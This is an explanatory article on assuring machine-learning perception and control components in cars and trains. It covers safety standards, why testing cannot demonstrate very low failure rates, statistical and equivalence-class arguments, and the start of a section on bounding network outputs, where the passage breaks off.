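# Assuring machine-learning components in road and rail control systems

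## The path from sensor to actuator, and what safety standards require

A learned controller is a component of a vehicle's control system whose behaviour comes from training on data, and which decides, or helps decide, what the vehicle does. In a car, it may detect pedestrians, choose a path through traffic or command the steering. In a train, it may detect obstacles on the track or classify trackside signals, which the driver would otherwise do. Assurance means gathering evidence that such a system is acceptably safe for its intended use, and keeping that evidence valid while the system is in service. Engineers' established methods for assuring conventional software assume that people specified what the software should do and then wrote code to match, whereas a learned controller gets its behaviour from training.

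The first fully automatic metros date from the 1980s, in Kobe and Lille, according to *Machine Learning Algorithm in Railway Safety Critical Applications*, a paper by Boucault, Bahloul and colleagues from the French rail safety authority. Metros of this type exchange data with equipment along their own protected track, so they do not have to recognise signals or people in camera images, as a driverless train on an open main line must. Rail engineers use a scale called the grade of automation (GoA) to describe how work is divided between equipment and staff. At GoA 2 the equipment drives and a human driver supervises it, while at GoA 4 the train needs no staff on board. As of late 2023, no prototype for open lines had reached GoA 4 with full type certification, the approval of a design for service, according to *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural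 Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023).

### From camera image to brake pressure

The decision chain is the sequence from sensing through perception, prediction and planning to control and actuation. For example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The camera produces an image of perhaps two million pixels. Perception software turns the image into a list of objects, with an entry such as "pedestrian, 28 m ahead, 1 m to the right, confidence 0.83". Prediction estimates where the objects will be over the next few seconds and places the pedestrian in the car's lane. Planning compares the available manoeuvres and selects a deceleration of 6 m/s², which would stop the car in about 16 m. Control converts that deceleration into a brake pressure and adjusts the pressure many times a second as the measured deceleration drifts from the target. In actuation,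 a hydraulic unit builds up the pressure and the pads grip the discs.

Each stage uses only the output of the stage before it. Suppose the perception software detects a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.3, but its designers have set it to discard anything below 0.5. The software leaves the pedestrian off its object list, and the planner holds the speed, as designed. Failing to report an obstacle that is present is a false negative, and no later stage can correct it from the object list alone.

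In a modular design like this one, the learned components are usually in perception, often in prediction and sometimes in planning. Control and actuation remain conventional. Peleska and colleagues restrict learned components further, to sensing and perception, in their design for a driverless freight train. A conventional program, the kernel, decides whether to apply the brakes.

An end-to-end design replaces most of the chain with one network, which turns camera images into a trajectory or into steering and braking commands. Its developers train the whole network at once, typically on recordings of human driving. Training can then tune everything towards good driving, and no information is lost at interfaces that engineers fixed in advance. But losing those interfaces makes assurance much harder. An engineer can check a modular design by comparing its object list with the real street, or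 by testing the planner alone on invented lists, whereas in an end-to-end design the command may be the only output whose meaning anyone can check. Some developers have the network produce an object list as well, but the command need not depend on it, so a correct list is weak evidence for a correct command.

Both designs rest on neural networks, which are long formulas with adjustable numbers. A network's basic unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero: y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Thousands of such units form a layer, each layer feeds the next, and the last one produces the result, for instance a score for "person" and a score for "no obstacle". In supervised training, the usual method for perception, people label a large set of images with the right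 answers. The training program runs an image through the network, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over the whole set many times. Once the developers freeze the weights, an ordinary network gives the same output for the same image every time. However, no person chose the individual weights, so nobody can tell by inspecting them which images will produce which output.

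### Unsafe actuator states and safe states

An unsafe actuator state is a brake, traction or steering command that is technically valid but leads to a hazard in the present situation. It is valid in that its value is within range and it arrives on time in the right format, so a simple check on the data line would not detect the problem. In the example above, zero brake pressure is a valid command, but it kills the pedestrian.

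Braking for an obstacle that does not exist can be as dangerous as failing to brake for a real one. Suppose two cars are travelling at 120 km/h, one second (33 m) apart, and the front car brakes at 7 m/s² for a false detection. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the rear car travels 50 m before it starts to brake, and it hits the front car. With a two-second gap, it would have stopped about 17 m behind. Whether full braking is safe therefore depends on the traffic behind the car, which a forward camera does not show. The safety of a steering command also depends on the situation. Turning the front wheels by 5 degrees takes a typical car round an ordinary bend at 30 km/h, but at 120 km/h the same angle requires several times the grip that tyres have, and the car leaves its lane.

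Boucault and colleagues give a railway example in which the consequence of an error depends on which classes are confused. A camera-based detector classifies what lies ahead as no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train makes an emergency stop for a human, animal, tree or rock, and leaves traction unchanged for no obstacle. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a train should not halt beside a fire. Confusing a tree with a rock therefore doesn't change the train's response, but mistaking a person for smoke makes it speed up towards them. A single accuracy figure for the detector doesn't distinguish between these errors, and they conclude that nobody can assess the learned component without the system around it.

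A safe state is a condition the vehicle can enter after a fault without creating a new hazard. For most trains, the safe state is standstill. The interlocking, the trackside system that sets and locks routes, keeps other trains away from the section a halted train occupies. Despite exceptions such as the fire just mentioned, a designer can usually have the train respond to a detected fault by braking, without needing its other functions to keep working.

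A stopped car has no comparable protection. If it loses its cameras on a motorway and stops where it is, it blocks a live lane and the next driver may hit it. To become safe it has to reach the hard shoulder or an exit, so some perception, some planning and the steering must keep working after the fault. Fault handling is therefore harder for a car than for a train, even though the car stops in a fraction of the distance. The safe state does not help either vehicle against a false negative, because a detector that wrongly reports a clear path raises no alarm, so nothing triggers the move to safety.

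### Stopping distances

A vehicle braking from speed v at constant deceleration a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. On a dry road, a car can brake at around 7 m/s², so from 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) it needs about 79 m. A train has far less grip because its steel wheels run on steel rails. Braking from the same speed at 0.7 m/s², it needs about 794 m and takes some 48 seconds to stop.

These distances cover braking only. Each second between the camera image and the first brake pressure adds 33 m, which is over 40 per cent of the car's braking distance but only about 4 per cent of the train's. So a car's detector has to be fast, and a train's detector has to work at long range.

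In a camera that spreads a 60-degree view over 1,920 pixels, an adult 1.7 m tall appears about 36 pixels high at 79 m and fewer than four pixels high at 794 m. A longer lens enlarges the figure but narrows the view, and on a curve the track runs out of it. The detector must also decide which track the object is on, because an obstacle on a neighbouring line calls for no braking, as Peleska and colleagues point out. In the same camera, tracks 4 m apart appear about eight pixels apart at 794 m.

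Slower trains need much less detection range, because braking distance falls with the square of speed. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² stops in just under 200 m from 60 km/h. If its detector is dependable only out to 300 m, the train can run at no more than about 74 km/h and still stop for what it detects. Peleska and colleagues restrict their own case to trains at up to 120 km/h, arguing that nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based obstacle detection at higher speeds.

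Human drivers are limited by the same braking distances, which is why railways depend on signals, fences and level-crossing barriers more than on the driver's eyesight. If someone climbs onto the line 200 m ahead of a train travelling at 120 km/h, the train will still be moving at about 104 km/h when it reaches them, even if detection is instant and faultless. A fair requirement for obstacle detection has to distinguish collisions that earlier braking could prevent from those that no detector could prevent.

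### How engineers assure conventional safety software

Well before any code exists, engineers carry out a hazard analysis of the vehicle. They list what could go wrong ("the train does not brake for an obstacle"), trace the causes and judge the consequences. In rail, they then set a tolerable hazard rate (THR), the highest accepted frequency of the hazard per hour of operation. According to an older CENELEC guide, *Railway applications*, they next divide the THR among the functions that could cause the hazard and use a table to convert each function's share into a safety integrity level.

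The safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, grades how rigorously engineers must develop a safety function and how rarely it may fail dangerously. For their train's obstacle detection, Peleska and colleagues work with SIL 3 and a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous failure in more than a thousand years of continuous running. In *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues give a figure for SIL 4 of around 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in roughly 114,000 years. They compare it with the 99 per cent accuracy that counts as excellent in ordinary AI work, which is measured per decision rather than per hour. A detector that handles ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, and at 99 per cent accuracy 360 of them would be wrong. Not every wrong decision leads to a hazard, but the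 gap is still large, and hazard rates this low are far below what trial running can measure directly.

Carmakers use a related scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could still control it. The worst combination yields ASIL D.

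Engineers can calculate hardware failure rates from data on components that wear out or break at random. Software does not wear out; its faults are design mistakes that exist in every copy and appear whenever an input triggers them. The rail software standard EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), published by the European electrotechnical standards committee CENELEC, states that there is no known way to prove that reasonably complex safety software contains no faults. (EN 50716 replaces EN 50128, and countries had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting national standards.) A safety integrity level (SIL) for software therefore prescribes a way of working. Nobody has measured the failure rate of a SIL 4 program, so the claim that it fails less than once in a hundred million hours is an inference from the care taken in writing it.

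The development process is a chain of documents and checks, which engineers often draw as a V. They break the system requirements into software requirements, an architecture, components and finally code down the left side. They test the components, then the integrated parts, then the whole up the right side. CENELEC calls for independence between the people who write the software and those who check it, and for an assessor to judge the result. Traceability is mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4, so a reader can follow each requirement to the code that fulfils it and each piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

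Suppose the requirement is that the train applies the emergency brake if an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance plus a margin m. The code is one line: if d < v²/(2a) + m, then brake. A reviewer can compare it with the requirement word by word. A tester knows where mistakes are likely, and tries distances just above and just below the limit, and a deceleration of zero, which would make the division fail. Code coverage then measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. For components at SIL 3 or 4, CENELEC lets testers aim either to run every path through the code, or to take every branch and also exercise either the combined conditions or the flow of data. This code has two branches, brake and do not brake, so a handful of tests leaves very little room for an undetected error.

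### Where the process breaks down

If a trained network replaces that line and must detect a person on the track in time for the train to stop, much of the process still applies. The hazard analysis and the THR do not depend on the technology. The program that multiplies inputs by weights and the program that trained the network are both ordinary software, and engineers can develop them to the required SIL.

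The process that safety standards require breaks down when someone has to divide the requirement into statements precise enough to code. A network is needed because nobody can define a person in terms of pixel values, and a set of labelled images takes the place of the definition. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe this as a change from specification-driven to data-driven development. It removes the specification that every later step refers to. In an annex to EN 50716, CENELEC likewise observes that machine learning does not decompose system requirements into traceable components.

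The later checks can still be carried out, but they provide little assurance. Requirements cannot be traced to the network's weights, because no single weight or identifiable group of weights fulfils a given requirement. A code review can show only that the arithmetic is correct. A handful of test images can achieve close to 100 per cent code coverage, because the same few lines of multiplication and addition process every image, but this reveals almost nothing about how the network handles other images. Testers also cannot target the boundary between images the network classes as "person" and those it classes as "no obstacle", because nobody has specified where that boundary lies.

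Boucault and colleagues write that complete rules, correctly coded and executed, guarantee the expected result in a conventional program but not in a learned one, where the result also depends on parameter values set by training. They name three ways those values can be wrong. The chosen type of network may be unable to fit the true boundary. The training images may not represent what the train will encounter. Training may also settle on weights that are better than nearby alternatives when much better ones exist elsewhere. Even a flawless code review would miss these problems because they are not coding errors.

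Engineers now check training data with much of the care they once kept for requirements, and they can trace some of a network's behaviour back to the data. But the data are only a partial specification. A written rule such as "d < v²/(2a) + m" applies to every distance, including cases its author never pictured, whereas a collection of images settles the right answer only for those images. The network is useful because it generalises to other images, but the data do not show whether it does so correctly. CENELEC lists machine learning as "not recommended" for software at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, although a developer may still use it with a documented justification. A draft amendment, EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), would add guidance without changing the requirement.

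For cars, ISO 26262 deals with hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. This leaves a gap, because a driver-assistance system can fail without any fault in its electronics or software. Its camera might be clean, its processor sound and its code running exactly as written, yet the car does not brake because the system fails to detect a man carrying a mattress across the road. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues trace the need for a further kind of standard to cases like this.

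ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), fills the gap with "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from insufficiencies in a function's specification or performance. The specification is insufficient if the developers never considered people carrying large objects, and the performance is insufficient if they did but the network still misses some of these people at dusk. ISO (2022) defines an acceptable level of safety as covering hazards from both insufficiencies and failures, so a carmaker needs ISO 21448 in addition to ISO 26262. Neither standard supplies the missing specification of what a person looks like in pixels. Under ISO 21448, the question is whether the remaining risk is reasonable, and answering it takes a different kind of evidence from a traced requirement.

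Whether a detector performs well enough depends on the conditions it has to work in. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as places, speeds, weather and traffic, in which a system is meant to operate. For a regional train, it might include a top speed, a range of light levels and a limit on fog. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, a report on a Siemens case study of a driverless regional train, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) base the system requirements, tests and safety case on the ODD. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

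Railways have long required safety cases. EN 50129, the standard for electronic signalling systems, prescribes their structure and contents, and CENELEC updated it in May 2026 (*Railway Application*, 2026). But the rail standards have no counterpart to ISO 21448. Zeller and Schnitzer found that EN 50126, the standard for the overall rail safety process, did not yet address how to develop or assure a machine-learning model. Peleska and colleagues propose applying ISO 21448 and the American standard UL 4600 to the obstacle detector, and the existing rail standards to the rest of the train.

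## Why testing cannot cover everything a learned controller may do

Testing a learned controller means giving it inputs, such as camera images or recorded traffic, and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Developers test on a large scale and find many faults this way. But tests alone cannot show that a controller never issues a dangerous command, or that it does so less than once in ten million hours. Several arguments support this conclusion, though some are weaker than they first appear, and researchers have proposed serious ways around others.

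### The number of possible inputs

Suppose a planner takes 12 input signals, such as the car's own speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a tester tries each at 100 levels. That makes 100¹², or 10²⁴, combinations. A computer running a million tests a second would need about 32 billion years to test them all. If the planner also uses the recent past, the tester has to try sequences, and ten successive readings of the same signals allow 10²⁴⁰ of them. For a camera image of two million pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, the number of possible images has more than 14 million digits.

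These figures are right, but a large number of possible inputs does not by itself make a controller hard to test. The braking rule d < v²/(2a) + m takes four numbers. If a computer stores each in 32 bits, there are about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations, many more than for the 12 signals, yet a handful of tests is nearly enough. Anyone who reads the code can see that it treats all inputs on one side of the limit alike, so one test can stand for trillions of others. In addition, most possible images are random speckle that no vehicle camera will ever record.

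The number of possible inputs matters for a network because a tester cannot group them by reading the code. Two images that look the same to a person may get different outputs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from DAVE-2, Nvidia's self-driving platform. Given one image of a road, the network correctly steered left. Given a slightly darker copy, it steered right, into the guardrail. Passing a test on the first image was no evidence about the second, so the argument from the number of inputs also depends on the claim that nobody can sort them into groups the network handles alike. A group of researchers in Bremen disputes that claim.

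### Coverage of code and of neurons

Code coverage is nearly useless for a network, because every image runs the same code. Pei and colleagues found that in most of the networks they tried, a single randomly chosen input ran 100 per cent of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons, the basic units of the network.

Neuron coverage is a proposed replacement for code coverage when testing neural networks. A tester picks a threshold and counts a neuron as covered if at least one test input raises its output above that threshold. Neuron coverage is the fraction of neurons that are covered.

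The tool DeepXplore searches for tests that raise the share of a network's neurons activated during testing. It starts from an ordinary image and several networks trained for the same task, then changes the image step by step to make the networks disagree and to activate neurons not yet covered. Nobody has to label the images, because if two networks steer in opposite directions, at least one is probably wrong. On 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, the tool produced an error-revealing test about once a second on a laptop. Its inputs covered 34.4 per cent more neurons on average than the same number of random ones. However, it cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share.

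DeepXplore showed that a guided search finds errors, but most evidence suggests that high neuron coverage does not mean few errors remain. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, across 210 combinations of network, data, measure and test-set size. It concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) found coverage neither effective nor efficient for deciding which tests to run first.

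Testing cannot cover everything a learned controller may do, probably because a network's output depends on combinations of neurons. If each of 10,000 neurons can be on or off, there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ patterns. Not all of them can occur, but a test set that activates every neuron at least once still covers only a tiny fraction of those that can.

Some later measures divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others measure how far a test input lies from the training data. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan et al., 2021) proposed NLC, a measure based on how the outputs of a whole layer vary together, and reported that it tracks both the diversity of a test set and its ability to reveal faults.

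Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC does not measure coverage. For a single neuron, it equals the variance of the outputs. Two tests with outputs +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding two more, with outputs +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues had suggested updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and varied by up to 10.42 per cent in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that it could still guide a tool that generates tests. This whole family of measures helps testers find faults, but does not justify a claim in a safety case that none remain.

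### What failure-free hours can show

Testers could ignore the inside of the network and run the vehicle for long enough to put an upper limit on its failure rate. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). If λ were 3/T, this probability would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, and it would be smaller still for any higher rate. So after T hours without a dangerous failure, testers can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/T.

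The bound gives the test time for any target rate:

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One train running non-stop | 1,000 trains, 5,000 hours a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 22 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 6 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 600 years |

The middle row is the target that Peleska and colleagues set for obstacle detection. The target is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 trains would run 150 million hours in 30 years and, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, would still have about 15 dangerous misses. Six years of testing with 1,000 trains is enough only if no failure occurs. A single failure raises the bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T, which extends the testing to nine and a half years.

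Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that if a system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, testers would wait on average over a million years for its first failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Reliability growth models extrapolate from the faults that programmers have already found and fixed. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching the required reliability would take 23 fixes, and finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps only slow systems. Even a program that receives one input a minute, tested at a thousand times its normal speed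 against a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, would need 42 years of testing to find its last fault.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result by another route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They considered an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program survives a further t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer has even odds of another 1,000. Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion, or begin with strong reasons to trust the program.

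Road vehicles are held to a lower safety standard because they are compared with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their baseline. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the cars' own death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, a few million miles are enough, so test driving can establish the injury rate of driverless cars well before their death rate. Mileage from fleets in public service is also useful evidence, but it comes after other road users have been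 exposed to the risk.

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble later use, that testers notice every failure and that the failure rate stays constant. Simulation makes it easier to add test hours, but the results then depend more on the first two assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier article, observe that doubts about the simulator and about the program that judges each result then limit confidence more than the number of tests does. For example, a billion simulated hours can show how a camera-based detector performs in simulated fog, which may differ from real fog. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a common reading of their work, that nobody can ever demonstrate a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

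### Retraining

Failure-free hours are evidence about the exact system that ran them. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, Koopman (2025) lists this limitation among the threats to calculations like RAND's. Every software update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience, and so may every change in where the vehicles drive.

Conventional software has the same problem to a lesser degree. When a programmer changes one function, engineers can use traceability and code review to find which other functions the change affects, and much of the old evidence stays valid. Retraining, however, can change every weight in a network at once. Developers may add images of electric scooters to fix a weakness and find that the detector has become worse at detecting wheelchairs. If the operator of 1,000 trains retrains the detector every six months, each version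 collects 2.5 million hours, and the 3/T bound never falls below 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, twelve times the target.

Developers can reduce this problem by replaying old recordings to each new version to check whether it still handles situations the fleet has already met. For a detector, this can recover a good part of the lost evidence. However, thirty million hours of recordings at ten images a second contain about a trillion images, and a person or another system has to know the right answer for each. Replay also cannot test a planner properly, because the traffic in a recording does not react when the new version brakes earlier than the old one did.

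Refusing to retrain a controller leaves known faults in service, but retraining can weaken the evidence that the controller is safe even when it improves safety. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that most reliability growth models assume an ordinary bug fix works, but that a bad fix can add a new fault, with no limit to how much worse that fault may be. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), however, cites a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

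### What counts as an obstacle

A test compares a component's output with the right answer. For a train's obstacle detector, the right answer depends on what counts as an obstacle, and nobody has a complete definition. A person on the track is an obstacle, a plastic bag is not, and a branch may or may not be, depending on its thickness. A track worker standing a metre from the rail with his back to the train is outside the train's path but may step into it. An engineer can add a rule for each such case, but the next season of running will produce cases that no rule covers.

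Labelled images do not make testing complete. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) note in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that people may label the same image differently. Where they do, even a perfect classifier's output would not match some of the labels, and no training can remove these errors.

Whether a fleet has run 30 million hours without a failure depends on what its operator counts as a failure. Counting one disputed branch as a failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/T to 4.7/T. However, people agree about most objects that could kill someone or derail a train, and a developer can define a narrower requirement, such as detecting every standing adult on the train's own track within 300 m in daylight. Tests can then support a claim about that requirement, but the claim would not cover a man lying down.

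### Testing by scenario

Most hours on a railway line are uneventful, so a tester learns little from them. Scenario-based testing concentrates on the situations that matter. According to GlobalSpec, a trade publication, the RAND report suggested it as one of several alternatives, along with simulators, accelerated testing and pilot studies.

Suppose a train meets a person on a level crossing at dusk once in 1,000 hours. To keep missed detections in this scenario below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the detector may miss no more than one such person in 10,000. By the same rule of three, 30,000 staged or simulated encounters without a miss would show this with 95 per cent confidence, replacing 30 million hours of ordinary running. A developer repeats the exercise for each scenario, multiplies each miss probability by how often the scenario occurs, and adds up the results.

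*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) applies a related idea to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway. Earlier work used one set of error probabilities for all conditions. The newer analysis splits the images into bright and dark groups, gives each its own error probabilities, and uses these to calculate how likely the aircraft is to stray too far from the centreline.

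The saving depends on the developer knowing how often each scenario occurs, on the variations within each scenario matching those in real life, and on the list of scenarios being complete. The last assumption is the hardest to defend. If an unlisted situation occurs once in a million hours and the detector always gets it wrong, it adds 10⁻⁶ per hour to the failure rate, ten times the whole target. Bloomfield and Rushby report a similar criticism of carmakers' experiments on the safety of the intended functionality, which are often massive but still incomplete. Scenario testing removes most of the testing otherwise needed to show that a detector handles known dangers, but another method is needed for unknown ones.

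### Starting from earlier evidence

The even odds of Littlewood and Strigini apply to an observer with no other information. Engineers usually have some, for instance about how carefully a team built the system. Bayesian inference combines such prior belief with test results. The usual form requires a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, and choosing one tends to introduce assumptions that no evidence supports. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 95 per cent confident that the system has no dangerous faults". Its result is the worst prediction that any distribution consistent with that statement would give.

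The simplest case shows how it works. Let θ be the prior confidence that the system has no faults. In the worst case, all the remaining belief, 1 − θ, sits on a single failure probability q per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the system has to respond correctly. After n demands without a failure, the probability of passing t more is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵗ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ].

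The method uses the value of q that makes this probability smallest. A very large q would have caused failures in the first n demands, and a very small one would cause none in the next t, so the worst value lies in between. For θ = 0.95 and t = 10n, the result is still about 96 per cent. An observer with no prior information would put the same probability at one in eleven.

Bloomfield and Rushby use this tenfold gain to plan how to introduce a system in stages, which they call bootstrapping. If the first year of service involves 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start. That year's experience then supports the next year, with more vehicles in service. According to them, Koopman has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it where there is justified confidence at the outset. He also objects that the first users carry more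 risk than later ones. They concede this but answer that the risk is acceptable at every stage.

Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks, assuming that the network stays frozen, its surroundings do not change, and demands are independent of one another. Successive camera images are not independent, because a detector that misses a person in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. A demand therefore has to be something like a whole encounter. Researchers are working on relaxing all three assumptions.

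The result also depends heavily on θ. If θ falls from 95 to 50 per cent, the probability of passing the next 10n demands falls from 96 to about 60 per cent. For conventional software, θ comes from reviews, proofs and a disciplined process, and even there it is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who knows only that all n previous projects succeeded should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). By that formula, 95 per cent confidence takes 18 successful projects in a row. Strigini warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) that expensive analyses in support of very low accident probabilities often turn out to be wrong.

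It is hardly credible to start by assuming that a network has no faults at all. Zhao and colleagues allow weaker prior assumptions, such as confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ per demand. They propose to derive these from how developers collected the data, chose the type of network, trained it and verified its robustness. Conservative Bayesian inference makes good use of such prior evidence but depends on other work to produce it, and how to turn that work into a defensible number remains an open problem.

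### Dividing the image space into classes

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) argue in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* that a network's inputs can be grouped, and they propose deriving the groups from the trained network itself. Two images belong to the same equivalence class if one can be changed continuously into the other while the network's output stays the same throughout. The images that a detector reports as obstacles fall into many separate connected regions, each of which is a class.

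The tester then draws random images of real obstacles from a large database and records which class each one falls into. How many draws it takes to hit every class is the coupon collector's problem, named after people who collect a full set of picture cards. If class i has probability pᵢ, the expected number is

E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ(1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx.

If test images are drawn at random from 100 equally likely classes, it takes about 519 images on average to see every class at least once. Rare classes can raise this number sharply. If one class appears only once in 10,000 images, the average is at least 10,000.

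The dangerous images show obstacles that fit none of the known classes and that the network reports as a clear track. To look for them, Gleirscher and colleagues suppose that one more class exists, with probability p_u. They calculate how many draws would hit this class and all the known ones with high confidence, and extend the test to that length. If nothing new turns up, they conclude at that confidence level that the list is complete. Peleska and colleagues later refined the estimate. They add the probabilities of all classes known to contain missed obstacles to the estimated probability of undiscovered classes, all of which they count as misses, and then add a margin of error.

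The method still needs many images to cover rare classes. The chance of never drawing a class with probability p_u in n images is about e^(−n·p_u), so ruling this out with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 3/p_u images, just as before. The number is manageable because the Bremen group aims to confirm a miss probability of only about 4 per cent for a single network, with a margin of error of around 0.1 percentage points, and relies on redundant channels for the rest of the required safety. Simple random sampling could reach that precision with a few hundred thousand labelled images. Peleska and colleagues argue that the classes add a reason to believe that the tests have exercised the whole network.

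For this to hold, the database has to contain obstacles in the proportions in which trains meet them, and the draws must be independent. The mathematics replaces some of the network's functions with smooth approximations, which must not change the classes. The grouping guarantees only that the network gives all images in a class the same output, not that the output is right. Suppose the network outputs "no obstacle" for an empty track, for a track with a man in grey overalls on it, and for every image in a gradual change from one to the other. The two images are then in the same class, although the output is wrong for the second. Someone has to check that this does not happen. Retraining produces new classes, so the tests have to be repeated.

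### Tests combined with an understanding of the design

Airliners meet failure-rate targets near 10⁻⁹ per hour, and their safety record supports this, although nobody tested them for a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to the other evidence used in certification. Engineers establish why the requirements make the aircraft safe, why the design meets the requirements, why the code matches the design, and that anything extra in the code is harmless. This gives them good reason to believe that few or no faults remain, and a feasible amount of testing then confirms that belief.

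Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand learned components, because developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. They conclude that designers should trust the network as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers can understand and assure. They contrast this with trying to make the network itself trustworthy through careful training, fine-tuning and automated examination. They see merit in both approaches and describe a spectrum between them, partly because a component that guards a driverless car often needs machine learning too, at least to perceive other vehicles.

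Their argument explains why the replies above only partly succeed. Scenario lists, prior confidence and equivalence classes all rely on knowledge from outside the test results, and each is only as strong as that knowledge. A learned controller may still be safe enough, and showing this may not require understanding it fully. For a particular hazard, a partial insight may be enough, such as a proof that the steering command never exceeds a given angle.

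Such proofs can cover infinitely many inputs without testing. For the one-neuron network y = max(0, 2x − 1), algebra shows that y stays between 0 and 1 for every x between 0 and 1. Verification tools extend this reasoning to networks with many layers, although the computing time can rise steeply with size. Other components can also limit the harm from outputs that no test or proof covers. For example, a conventional program can brake whenever the measured distance falls below the stopping distance, whatever the network commands. Engineers can assure this program by established methods, as long as the distance measurement does not come from the same network.

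## Calculating bounds on a neural network's outputs

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a chosen set. It calculates bounds on what each neuron in the first layer can produce for any input in the set, uses them to calculate bounds for the next layer, and continues to the output, without running the network on the inputs one by one.

A network with two inputs and two neurons can illustrate the calculation. Input x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative values with zero. The brake command is y = h₁ − h₂, which must be at least 0.1 for all inputs in these ranges.

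### Intervals and linear bounds

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, stores only a smallest and a largest value for each quantity. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and x₁ − x₂ between 0.1 and 0.5. Neither is ever negative, so ReLU changes nothing. This gives y a lower bound of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and an upper bound of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Since 0 is below 0.1, interval arithmetic cannot confirm the requirement.

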